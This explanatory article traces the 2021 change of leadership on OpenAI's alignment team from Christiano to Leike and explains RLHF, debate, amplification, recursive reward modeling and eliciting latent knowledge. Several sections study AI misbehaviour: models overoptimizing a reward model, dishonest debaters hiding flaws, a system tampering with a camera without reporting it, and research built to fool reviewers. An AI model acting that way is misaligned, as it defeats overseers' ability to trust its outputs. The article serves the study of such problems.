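# The 2021 change of leadership on OpenAI's alignment team, from Paul Christiano to Jan Leike

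## The team Christiano led at the end of 2020

In January 2021 Paul Christiano left OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3, and Jan Leike came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to lead Christiano's former team. Commenters in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* reported both moves. The team had only seven members, but it was OpenAI's main alignment group, and companies later used its method of training language models on human judgments to turn them into chatbots.

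Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its users or developers intend. Geoffrey Irving, who ran the team before Christiano, described it to TIME as "making the machines do what we want". Language models such as GPT-3 need this work because they are trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, while a person who types in a question usually wants an answer.

In 2020 the team was still called Reflection. Irving (2019) listed it as one of four safety subteams in *Safety at OpenAI*, the slides for a talk in April 2019. Clarity tried to interpret how neural networks work inside, Robustness studied what can go wrong even when the training objective is right, and Foresight studied how networks change as they grow. Reflection's job was to learn what people want by asking them questions, and to arrive at answers they would still endorse "after reflection". Irving reasoned that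 OpenAI wanted moral and honest systems, but nobody had a satisfactory formal definition of either word. Researchers could instead collect many human judgments, train a network to predict them, and train the AI system against that predictor.

Irving later explained the move to language models in an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He, Christiano and Dario Amodei had been working on safety methods as thought experiments and small mathematical models. The methods required people and machines to talk problems through, so testing them required models that could handle language. The team picked summarization because it seemed that a judge would need only the article and the summary. Irving came to think this was wrong, since a good summary often explains jargon or converts a currency using facts that the article lacks.

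### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The team's method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it to posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people often end a long post with their own short summary. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts. They first trained GPT-3-style models to imitate the posters' summaries. But a model trained by imitation learns from careless summaries as well as good ones, and the training objective gives no special weight to serious errors such as invented facts.

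The team hired labelers, showed them a post with two candidate summaries, and asked which was better. In earlier work along these lines, the labelers' idea of quality had differed from the researchers', and the resulting summaries pleased only the labelers. This time the researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking their choices. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The dataset contained 64,832 comparisons.

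From the comparisons the team trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. It takes a post *x* and a summary *y* and returns a single number, *r*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *y*), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. If the human preferred summary *y*<sub>i</sub> to the other one, *y*<sub>1−i</sub>, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

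Here *D* is the set of human judgments, 𝔼 is the average over it, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives one summary a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first summary. If the labeler prefers it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler picks the other one, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training shifts the weights further to correct the mistake. Only the difference between scores affects the loss (12 and 11 would give the same 73%), so the team afterwards shifted the scale to make the Reddit posters' own summaries average zero.

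The last step is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more probable. The obvious reward is the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from it:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the original imitation-trained model gives to the summary, and the numerator is the probability given by the model being trained, with weights φ. If training has made a summary ten times as probable as it was at the start, its reward falls by about 2.3β. The log term, averaged over the new model's outputs, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps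 the summaries similar to those used to train the reward model, for which its scores are more reliable.

The team tested the importance of this second function by training models against an early version of the reward model, with penalties of different strengths. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less even though the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model optimized hard enough against it will learn to produce outputs that it overrates.

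Within those limits the method worked well. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models' longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points, but labelers still preferred the summaries of a larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. Because the data had already taken thousands of hours of labelers' time, Stiennon and colleagues did not test whether spending the same money on excellent human-written summaries for the model to imitate would have produced as much improvement. Their result is strong evidence that feedback beats imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but weaker evidence that it beats imitation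 in general.

### When people cannot judge the output

All of this depends on a labeler who can tell a good summary from a bad one. Judging a summary of a Reddit post takes about a minute, but judging harder tasks may be impossible. The problem of giving good feedback on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate is called scalable oversight. In *Writeup*, a report on the team's work in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrated it with a physicist whose pay depends on how good his answers look to a layperson. He has an incentive to be lazy and little reason to avoid errors that nobody will notice. Similarly, a reward based on human ratings could work for the models of 2020 but fail for a system that knows more physics than its raters.

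In his 2019 slides, Irving had suggested that human supervision would probably start to fail when AI systems reached roughly human level. Beyond that level, the reward a person assigns may differ from the reward the system deserves. He proposed having AI systems help people supervise AI systems, and named three closely related ways to do this: iterated amplification, debate, and DeepMind's recursive reward modeling.

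### The members, and Irving's departure

Seven of the nine names on the summarization paper have a star: Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss and Christiano. The other two, Alec Radford and Dario Amodei, do not. The starred footnote describes the work as a joint project of the Reflection team and names Christiano as the team's lead.

The footnote does not establish that these seven people were the whole team. Howie Lempel, who later compiled public information about departures from OpenAI, took them to be the whole team, but warned that he had essentially no inside knowledge of the company. Christiano also told a reader of his 2020 hiring post that the team had seven people, though he did not list them. The two counts agree, so the roster is probably right. The doubtful case is Elizabeth Barnes, whom Irving had hired to run debate experiments with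 human participants. She belonged to a "Reflection-Humans" group in 2019, but the summarization paper mentions her only in the acknowledgements, for help with hiring labelers.

Christiano wrote in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in the spring of 2021, that he had taken over managing the team because Irving left. *AI Safety Institute*, a British government progress report (Hogarth 2024), also describes Irving as a former leader of Reflection.

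The exact date of Irving's departure seems not to be public, but he must have left between late 2019 and the publication of the summarization paper in 2020. Voss (2023) recalled that Irving hired her to the team in 2019, and Barnes and colleagues name him as one of four main researchers on their project in the second half of that year. By the time the summarization paper came out, Christiano was team lead, and Stiennon and colleagues thanked Irving for guidance on "earlier iterations of the project". UKTN reported in *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) that Irving spent two years at OpenAI, which is consistent with this range but doesn't narrow it without a starting date. Christiano's time as manager thus lasted between a few months and a little over a year.

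### How the team divided its work

The best account of the team's work in its last months under Christiano is his job advertisement, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* (Christiano, 2020). It lists three lines of work with a percentage beside each, presumably a share of the team's effort.

| Share | Work |
|---|---|
| 20% | Applying basic alignment methods to OpenAI's API, the commercial service through which customers used GPT-3 |
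| 60% | Extending existing methods to tasks too hard for people to evaluate |
| 20% | Conceptual research on tasks that no one knows how to oversee, and experiments with debates between people |

Wu lists in his résumé training the first beta version of OpenAI's "instruct series", models meant to follow a user's instructions. He gives no date, but the series is the kind of product that the commercial fifth of the effort was for.

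The team's largest project was training models to summarize more text than a human trainer has time to read, which became its work on summarizing whole books. The plan was for weaker models reading short passages to help people oversee stronger models reading long ones. Christiano considered the idea simple but hard to engineer. Some of the engineering had little to do with neural networks. The team maintained software that assigned tasks to about 70 people, ran a model on their answers, sent the results to someone else for evaluation, and tracked everyone's speed and quality.

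In the conceptual work, Christiano thought the biggest open problem was whether human overseers could use "knowledge" that a model had acquired in training. The debate experiments took another approach to the same problem, with people standing in for future AI systems. Two people who understood a tricky physics question debated it before a judge who did not, with one arguing honestly and the other defending a wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

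At first the dishonest debaters dodged awkward questions, so the researchers focused each round on one narrow claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited the vagueness of short statements, and the researchers responded with a form of cross-examination designed to expose inconsistent answers. The remaining problem was that a dishonest debater could build an argument so large that the honest one could not locate the flaw in it, even when sure there was one.

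Christiano expected successful ideas to move up this list, from concept to prototype to product. He saw the process as practice for when OpenAI or another organization would deploy an AI system powerful enough to transform society.

### Was GPT-3 close enough to the real problem?

Christiano thought researchers could usefully study alignment on GPT-3, though many people worried about advanced AI doubted that this was possible with the systems of 2020. He argued that GPT-3 resembled "prosaic" AGI, meaning a generally capable AI built by scaling up known techniques, without any fundamentally new insight about intelligence. If AGI arrives that way, researchers can work on its central alignment problems directly in GPT-3, without conjecture or loose analogy. "This is not meant to be a warm-up problem", he wrote. He also argued that the people deploying GPT-3 had a commercial reason to care whether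 the team succeeded, because customers were already paying for it and a model that tried to help them would be worth more than one that continued their text.

One commenter objected that nobody could define "helping", and that he would rather buy the best text predictor than one compromised by someone else's idea of helpfulness. The reply was that, even without a definition, imitating someone trying to help was better than imitating someone writing a web page, and that few customers wanted pure prediction.

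Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, had deeper doubts. He had praised the summarization results as "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems", and Christiano quoted the praise in his advertisement. In the comments, Christiano added that Yudkowsky still thought the team "pretty doomed", because Yudkowsky believed its plan only moved the most important difficulties into the part that was still vague and speculative. Christiano disagreed and thought the approach might still work. He hoped that either his side or MIRI would persuade the other on whether aligning prosaic AI is plausible.

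This account of Yudkowsky's view comes from the man he was criticizing, but it identifies a real feature of the plan. The 2020 results concerned tasks that people can check, and the hardest questions were in the 20% of the work furthest from a product. The debate experiments support his view to some extent. In August 2026, Irving told Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that there was still no good solution to the problem of the large argument with a hidden flaw, and that this problem could affect any method of scalable oversight. He also said that the leading AI companies were all still counting on some version of scalable oversight.

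## Why Christiano left, how Leike arrived, and what the Anthropic departures had to do with it

The change of leader came within weeks of a larger group of departures from OpenAI. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. Staff had heard the news at a meeting earlier that month. The group was planning a new project with less product development and more research, which became Anthropic. Mira Murati took over research, product and partnerships, and chief executive Sam Altman called safety a key part of her new role. The announcement did not mention Christiano or his team.

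Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. In March he started the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical work on alignment. He was still its only researcher on 27 April, when he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was working there full-time. Some databases put his exit from OpenAI in October, which must be wrong given these dates.

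Leike's arrival is harder to date exactly. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wrote only that Leike had joined recently, and later accounts date it only to "early 2021", so it is unclear whether he and Christiano overlapped at OpenAI. It is also unclear who recruited Leike, or whether Christiano had a say in the choice.

### Christiano's account of his reasons

Three months after leaving, Christiano took questions on a forum. One reader asked why so many people had left OpenAI at about the same time, and whether alignment researchers should still apply there.

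Christiano answered that he had left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He had always expected to go back to it, and he thought OpenAI was not the best place for it, for "a variety of reasons" he did not list. He would probably have moved sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the team. In another answer from the same session, he gave roughly even odds that someone could develop an algorithm that looks, on paper, as if it should just work for aligning powerful machine learning systems, which helps explain his interest in theory. Most people around him thought this much less likely, though they were glad for him to try.

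His other two reasons involved the departures. Many of the colleagues he used to talk to had left, so he gained less by staying and more by talking to people outside the company. The departures had also caused "safety-relevant shakeups", and he felt it was an unusually good time to change the management of his own team, though he added that this might have been a rationalization. He said the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence", although several important coincidences had played a part. He was reluctant to speak for anyone else who had left.

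Christiano was speaking publicly about a former employer whose alignment team he still supported, so his silence about any quarrel with management is weak evidence that there was none. But his main reason for leaving fits what he did next, which was to go straight to theoretical research. MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a biography from a training program for alignment researchers, still describes him as ARC's executive director. He also volunteered that the other departures had influenced him, which he could easily have left out.

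Christiano remained tentatively enthusiastic about the alignment team's work at OpenAI, though he said he was less well informed than he had been a few months earlier. He had spent much of his time there trying to build a team that applied the best available alignment methods to the most advanced models, and he noted that the team still existed "under Jan Leike". He gave two arguments for such teams. If alignment turns out to be only moderately hard, humanity may still fail by doing a poor job under pressure, and people who have practiced on real models are the best protection against that. If alignment is very hard and needs big new ideas, somebody will still have to test those ideas and use them. He also suggested DeepMind and Google to people who wanted to do this work.

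Another questioner asked Christiano to imagine that, a hundred years on, his research had clearly done more harm than good, and to explain how. He guessed, among other things, that he had provided "social cover for irresponsible projects", and that alignment techniques had brought dangerous AI closer by making it more useful to its developers. Both worries apply at least as well to an alignment team inside OpenAI as to a theorist outside it. Christiano replied that even someone working full-time to speed AI up would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work that reduces the danger. He thought the balance was comfortably positive unless alignment work achieved very little. One reader objected that if people worried about AI safety understand something about AI that the rest of the field has missed, they could speed it up far out of proportion to their numbers.

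### Leike's route to OpenAI

Leike already knew the team's method when he arrived. Filan, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, describes Leike's four years at DeepMind as work on RLHF and recursive reward modeling, Leike's proposal to use models trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate models on harder ones. Before that, according to his homepage, Leike wrote a 2016 doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter. Christiano had also trained as a theorist, with a doctorate from Berkeley.

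Christiano and Leike had already worked together on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, and were its first two authors. The paper used the procedure that Christiano's team later applied to summaries, except that people compared short video clips of simulated robots and video games instead of texts. In its biography of Christiano, METR credits him with leading the research, while Leike writes that he himself prototyped RLHF at DeepMind.

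Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who later led the engineering of GPT-3, were also among the paper's six authors. Both left OpenAI in the same wave of departures. The company lost three of the people behind its main alignment method within about two months, and it hired a fourth, Leike.

Leike explained why he joined in a post on X, which VentureBeat quoted when he resigned three years later. He wrote that he loved OpenAI's work on reward modeling, "most notably aligning #gpt3 using human preferences", and was "looking forward to building on it". An enthusiastic post about a new employer is weak evidence of his full motives, but the work he praised had grown out of his own, and he gave no sign in the post that he came to replace Christiano's program with a different one.

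### Did the alignment staff leave for Anthropic?

In August 2022, OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton disputed a common belief among people interested in AI safety that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had gone to Anthropic. If they had, Leike would have had few researchers to lead when he took over. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022), Hilton argued that the main alignment group at the time of the split, apart from interpretability, was the seven-person Reflection team. Four of the seven were still at OpenAI, and none were at Anthropic.

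Hilton was not neutral, and Altman and Murati reviewed a draft of his post, while Leike commented on it. Still, he wrote that the views were his own, and some were unwelcome to a company competing with others. He thought OpenAI should put more effort into alignment, and guessed that, if forced to choose, he would rather it slowed its work on making models more capable.

His critics in the comments accepted the numbers but objected to the impression they gave. One of them, who warned that he might be completely wrong, said a large group of people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked in all sorts of roles, including engineering. As he understood it, this group strongly disagreed with the leadership, mostly about safety, and Amodei took many of them with him when he left. He said others, such as Christiano, went elsewhere because they lost hope of doing useful safety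 work at OpenAI without Amodei.

Christiano's own account supports only part of this. He said that losing colleagues had made staying less attractive, but he did not say he had lost faith in safety work at OpenAI, and three months later he was recommending the company to applicants.

Another commenter had compiled a list of departures from public information, and it shows how much depends on where one draws the boundary of "alignment staff":

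- Christiano counts as one departure out of seven, although he led the team.
- Daniela Amodei, who oversaw the safety and policy teams, went to Anthropic. So did her brother Dario, who had led AI safety work before his promotion and was an author of the summarization paper. Neither counts among the seven.
- Chris Olah, the head of interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside), also went to Anthropic, as did Tom Henighan, a member of the technical safety staff outside the alignment team.
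- Several members of the policy team left for Anthropic too, including its director, Jack Clark.

The same commenter pointed to people who had joined OpenAI, including Leike, but cautioned that he had searched less carefully for new hires than for departures.

Hilton had conceded in the post itself that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split. Several of Olah's former colleagues stayed, he wrote, but most of them now worked on other things. This is a large exception, because Irving's 2019 slides listed interpretability as one of four safety subteams. Reflection was another, so counting Reflection alone covers only part of what OpenAI itself had called safety research.

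Four of the team's seven members were still at the company about twenty months after the split. Of the three who had left, only Christiano has a clear departure date in the record here. A team leader and a new recruit count equally in this figure. None of the seven moved directly to Anthropic, but that count leaves out Dario Amodei. If he counted as a member, the figure would be one in eight.

A commenter on the forum thread about Amodei's exit later gave a very different figure, writing that 90% of the people discussed there were working for Anthropic. But most of them were mentioned because they had left OpenAI, so the figure shows where people went after leaving, not what share of the safety staff left.

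So the popular belief was wrong about the team Leike took over and much closer to the truth about the people around and above it. At least four of Christiano's colleagues were still there to work with Leike, but they had lost their manager, the executives who had overseen safety, and most of the neighboring interpretability group.

After the criticism, Hilton added to his post that the count was not meant to give a complete picture of the split, which was "more complicated than I am able to explain here". In a March 2026 note, he wrote that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that he had abandoned many of its opinions. He also warned that the company and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". He still roughly endorsed a May 2024 retrospective on whether the claims had been accurate when he made them, though his views had since become somewhat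 more negative. The note is a good reason to discount the post's favorable descriptions of OpenAI's leadership. It is a weaker reason to doubt the count of seven, which Hilton did not single out and which his critics had accepted as literally true.

### Where the two leaders are now

Leike stayed at OpenAI for a little over three years. From July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led its Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. He resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted his explanation that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint resembles the one that Hilton's critic attributed to those who left in 2020, but Leike was describing his own years at the company, so it cannot confirm what happened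 before he arrived.

He then joined Anthropic, where his homepage and MATS's *Jan Leike* page say he co-leads the Alignment Science team. In September 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Evan Hubinger as alignment science lead. The two may share the job, or Leike's role may have changed.

Christiano founded ARC, later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and remained an adviser to its successor. He returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. Axios, in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, reported that he was also joining the company's board, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is a non-voting observer there. The Foundation credited him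 with leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, although Irving managed the team for part of that time.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision to join the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

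By November his estimate had risen. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he also wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought would take months at least. He acknowledged that few people shared this view, and did not say what anyone else at OpenAI thought.

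## What Leike kept and what he changed in the research plan

Leike took over a team working on a problem he had already studied at DeepMind. He and Christiano both expected RLHF to stop working once people could no longer judge a model's output. To get past this limit, Christiano had proposed iterated amplification and Leike had proposed recursive reward modeling. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed a third method, debate.

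The proposals are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same task. Suppose a company wants a model that can review a 100,000-line program and report whether it is safe to run, but nobody there has time to read all of it.

### Three ways to judge a long program

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, defined iterated amplification for a human expert *H* and a model *X*. The human gets a question, such as whether the program is safe, and splits it into subquestions, such as whether the login page leaks passwords. Copies of *X* answer the subquestions, and the human combines their answers into a final one. The human and the copies together form a system with the name Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*). *X* then learns to predict this system's answers, so each version of the model imitates a human who had help from the version before:

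$$X_{n+1} \approx \text{Amplify}^{H}(X_n)$$

At first *X* answers at random, so the human has to answer questions without its help. Once *X* can copy the simplest answers, the human can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and *X* learns those next. If all goes well, *X* ends up answering roughly as an enormous team of people would, without anyone having to assemble that team.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But the algorithm always split the problem correctly, so the experiment did not show whether people can do the same with a real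 program.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaced the cooperating copies with two opponents. Both models see the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. Each model is trained to maximize its own chance of winning. In the example, one model might answer that the program is safe. The other points to a line that sends passwords to an outside server, and the first replies that an earlier line has already encrypted them. The judge then has to check only that earlier line. A full justification would cover the whole program, while a debate follows a single path through the possible arguments. If both debaters are good at choosing that path, the result is evidence about the rest.

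This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They supported the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let the judge be an algorithm *H* that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question *q*. If the judge sees a single answer *x*, the method can handle problems of the form

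$$\exists x.\; H(q, x)$$

These make up the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. In a debate, the first player needs an opening statement that still wins after every possible reply:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

With perfect players and enough rounds, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters are imperfect and real judges are people, so the theorem is a reason to try debate but doesn't guarantee that it will work. In a small experiment, debate between models raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% for a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit.

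*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modeling, which extends RLHF. When a task is too hard for a person to judge alone, a model that has learned an easier task in the same way helps them evaluate the outputs. For example, when a new model is learning to review programs, an assistant that has learned to find bugs in short pieces of code helps the person decide which of two reviews is better. Once the reviewer is good enough, it can help people train a model for a harder task. Leike gave a similar example to 80,000 Hours in 2023, saying that it is much easier to confirm a bug an assistant has pointed out than to find all the bugs oneself.

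The proposal assumes that models can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and his colleagues conceded that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions. They proposed also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to come up with. This is why the model in the example must write a review instead of just answering "safe".

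| Proposal | Who produces the answer | Who helps the human | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | The human, by combining partial answers | Copies of the model in training | Teaches the model to predict the combined answer |
| Debate | Two competing models | Each model, by exposing the other's errors | Rewards each model for convincing the judge |
| Recursive reward modeling | The new model | An earlier model that has learned an easier task | Rewards the new model for answers that the human, with help, prefers |

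Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are more alike than they appear in the table. Christiano and colleagues trained *X* by imitation in their experiments, but they suspected that many important applications would instead train it to maximize a reward function learned from Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*). With that change, the two methods are nearly the same. In a December 2022 blog post, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike acknowledged that some people count his method as a kind of iterated amplification.

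But Leike thought most people mean the version based on imitation, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model. He objected that this version makes no use of people's ability to recognize better work than they can produce. If an engineer can recognize an excellent review but could not write one even with help, a model that imitates the engineer has no excellent review to copy. Recursive reward modeling can still reward an excellent review when the model happens to produce one.

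### The plan of August 2022

Leike's team published its plan, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), about a year and a half after he arrived. Leike wrote it with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jeff Wu, who had been on Christiano's team. They divided the work into three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people with evaluation, and training them to do alignment research.

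The first pillar continues the work on OpenAI's commercial service, to which Christiano had assigned a fifth of the team's effort. Its main result was InstructGPT, a set of models that follow instructions. People preferred InstructGPT to an ordinary language model 100 times larger, and the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Leike, Schulman and Wu still did not expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI, but they valued it as a component of the methods they hoped would be enough.

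The second pillar continues the work on tasks too hard for people to evaluate, to which Christiano had given 60% of the effort. Leike, Schulman and Wu named recursive reward modeling as their main direction, though they also wanted to use debate and iterated amplification. One of their examples of recursive reward modeling was the book-summary project, which had been the team's largest under Christiano.

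The remaining fifth had gone to conceptual research and debates between people. The new plan replaces these with training AI systems to do alignment research. The 2022 plan does not break down effort by area, so it is unclear how much work went into this. The amount was probably still small, since OpenAI wrote that its models were not yet capable enough to serve as research assistants.

Leike's team also turned some of the old conceptual work into an experiment. Christiano had thought the biggest open problem was whether human overseers could use what a model had learned in training. The team tried to measure part of this by comparing how well a model recognized flawed answers with how well it described the flaws. A large gap would mean that the model could detect flaws it did not describe. Leike wrote in December 2022 that the gap was surprisingly small, but he found it worrying that it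 was no smaller in larger models.

Leike, Schulman and Wu also acknowledged a gap in the plan, writing that OpenAI was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability. Two of OpenAI's four safety subteams had focused on these subjects in 2019.

### A complete solution or a good enough assistant

The largest change was in the goal. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that nobody knew of an indefinitely scalable solution, meaning an alignment method that would keep working however capable the models became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. They aimed instead for a system aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research, which Leike had called a minimal viable product in the March 2022 post *alignment mvp*. People would spend more and more of their time reviewing research by AI systems, and each generation of systems would help align the next.

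Leike's goal had been more ambitious in 2018, when he and his colleagues wanted methods that would work for agents with superhuman abilities and dismissed anything less as a stopgap. They already used the phrase "minimal viable product", but they meant a method that would be good enough in practice, and did not suggest that AI systems would do the research. Leike later wrote that he had pictured a once-and-for-all solution until the rise of large language models. He did not say whether he changed his mind before or after joining OpenAI.

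Christiano had left to look for the kind of solution that Leike was setting aside. In the spring of 2021, he gave it about even odds. His new organization published its first technical report that December.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and people pick the plan whose video looks best. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, could produce an equally good video. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense know about the trick, and the problem is to train it to tell people.

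An obvious method is to train the system to answer questions about easy cases, where people know the truth, but this might not keep it honest in hard ones. The system could do equally well in training by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person would believe after watching the video. The two answers differ only when the video fools the person, which is when an honest answer matters most.

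Christiano and colleagues worked on the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any case, however unlikely, in which it would fail. They wanted such a strict test because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, when it would be too late to develop another. Three methods, two of them partly Christiano's own, failed the test: debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling. They failed even on the generous assumption that each would produce honest and capable assistants, because training might give a model knowledge about the world far more efficiently than any assistant could explain that knowledge to people.

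Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem was solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The first figure is for this one problem, while his estimate from the spring was for alignment as a whole. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's later call for ideas from outsiders, the center could still describe a case that would defeat every strategy it had thought of.

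Leike and Christiano favored different approaches, but each thought the other's could work. Christiano already knew of Leike's. Three months before *alignment mvp*, Christiano and colleagues described people who hoped to oversee weaker AI systems with methods such as recursive reward modeling and then have those systems solve alignment. Christiano and his colleagues preferred not to depend on this hope, but they thought their own research could improve its chances by showing how far to trust the methods. The first reply to Leike's post in the forum thread *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* is apparently by Christiano. Its writer considered getting good alignment research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research oneself, and a major reason why his own work might not matter.

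### Is research easier to evaluate than to produce?

Leike's argument depends most on the claim that people can judge alignment research more easily than they can do it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* he pointed to many areas where judging is easier, including sports, consumer products and mathematics. His best numbers came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12. Yet committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the papers with the highest ratings.

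The 94% figure is more impressive. If each committee accepts a quarter of all papers, two committees choosing at random will agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% is only moderately better than chance. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers are right. And human authors seldom design papers to deceive reviewers.

Critics in the forum thread focused on deception. They argued that if training rewards research that looks good to a reviewer, it also rewards research that fools the reviewer. One critic supposed that 2<sup>200</sup> possible documents look like promising alignment proposals and that 2<sup>100</sup> of them are correct. A system that picked a promising-looking document at random would then have a 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of picking a correct one. Another commenter replied that by the same reasoning human researchers would almost always fail, since they also choose from the documents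 that look promising. This is a fair reply to the arithmetic, but people usually try to be right as well as convincing, and the dispute is about whether an AI system would do the same.

Leike answered that he doubted people on their own could reliably reject every bad proposal, but he was more optimistic that people with AI assistants could evaluate proposals better than they could produce them. Assisted evaluation was the second pillar of the plan, and OpenAI had conceded that it could amplify even subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.

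He also had an answer to the problem that had troubled the team's debate experiments, where a dishonest debater could build an argument too large for the honest one to refute. For example, it is easy to claim that a huge number is prime, but refuting the claim in a debate means finding a divisor, which can be extremely hard. Leike pointed out that people can learn how statistical tests for primes work and accept a test as evidence. The harder case is a model whose code depends on a reliable intuition that it cannot explain. Leike would throw that code away, even if it was correct. Doing so would put a commercial product at a disadvantage against its competitors, but he thought it would be acceptable for a research assistant.

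Leike also argued that if people cannot recognize good alignment research, then a human who solves the problem won't be able to convince anyone either. A critic thought people were more likely to be convinced too easily by arguments with hidden flaws. Leike is right that human research also needs good evaluation, but his argument does not show that people can evaluate it well.

### Are narrower systems easier to align?

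Leike also argued that a research assistant would be easier to align than a general-purpose system. It would have to match human experts in only a few fields, and it would not need internet access, long-term memory or goals of its own. It could also be useful without telling people everything it knew. He thought language models were a good starting point because they had already learned a great deal about human values from text.

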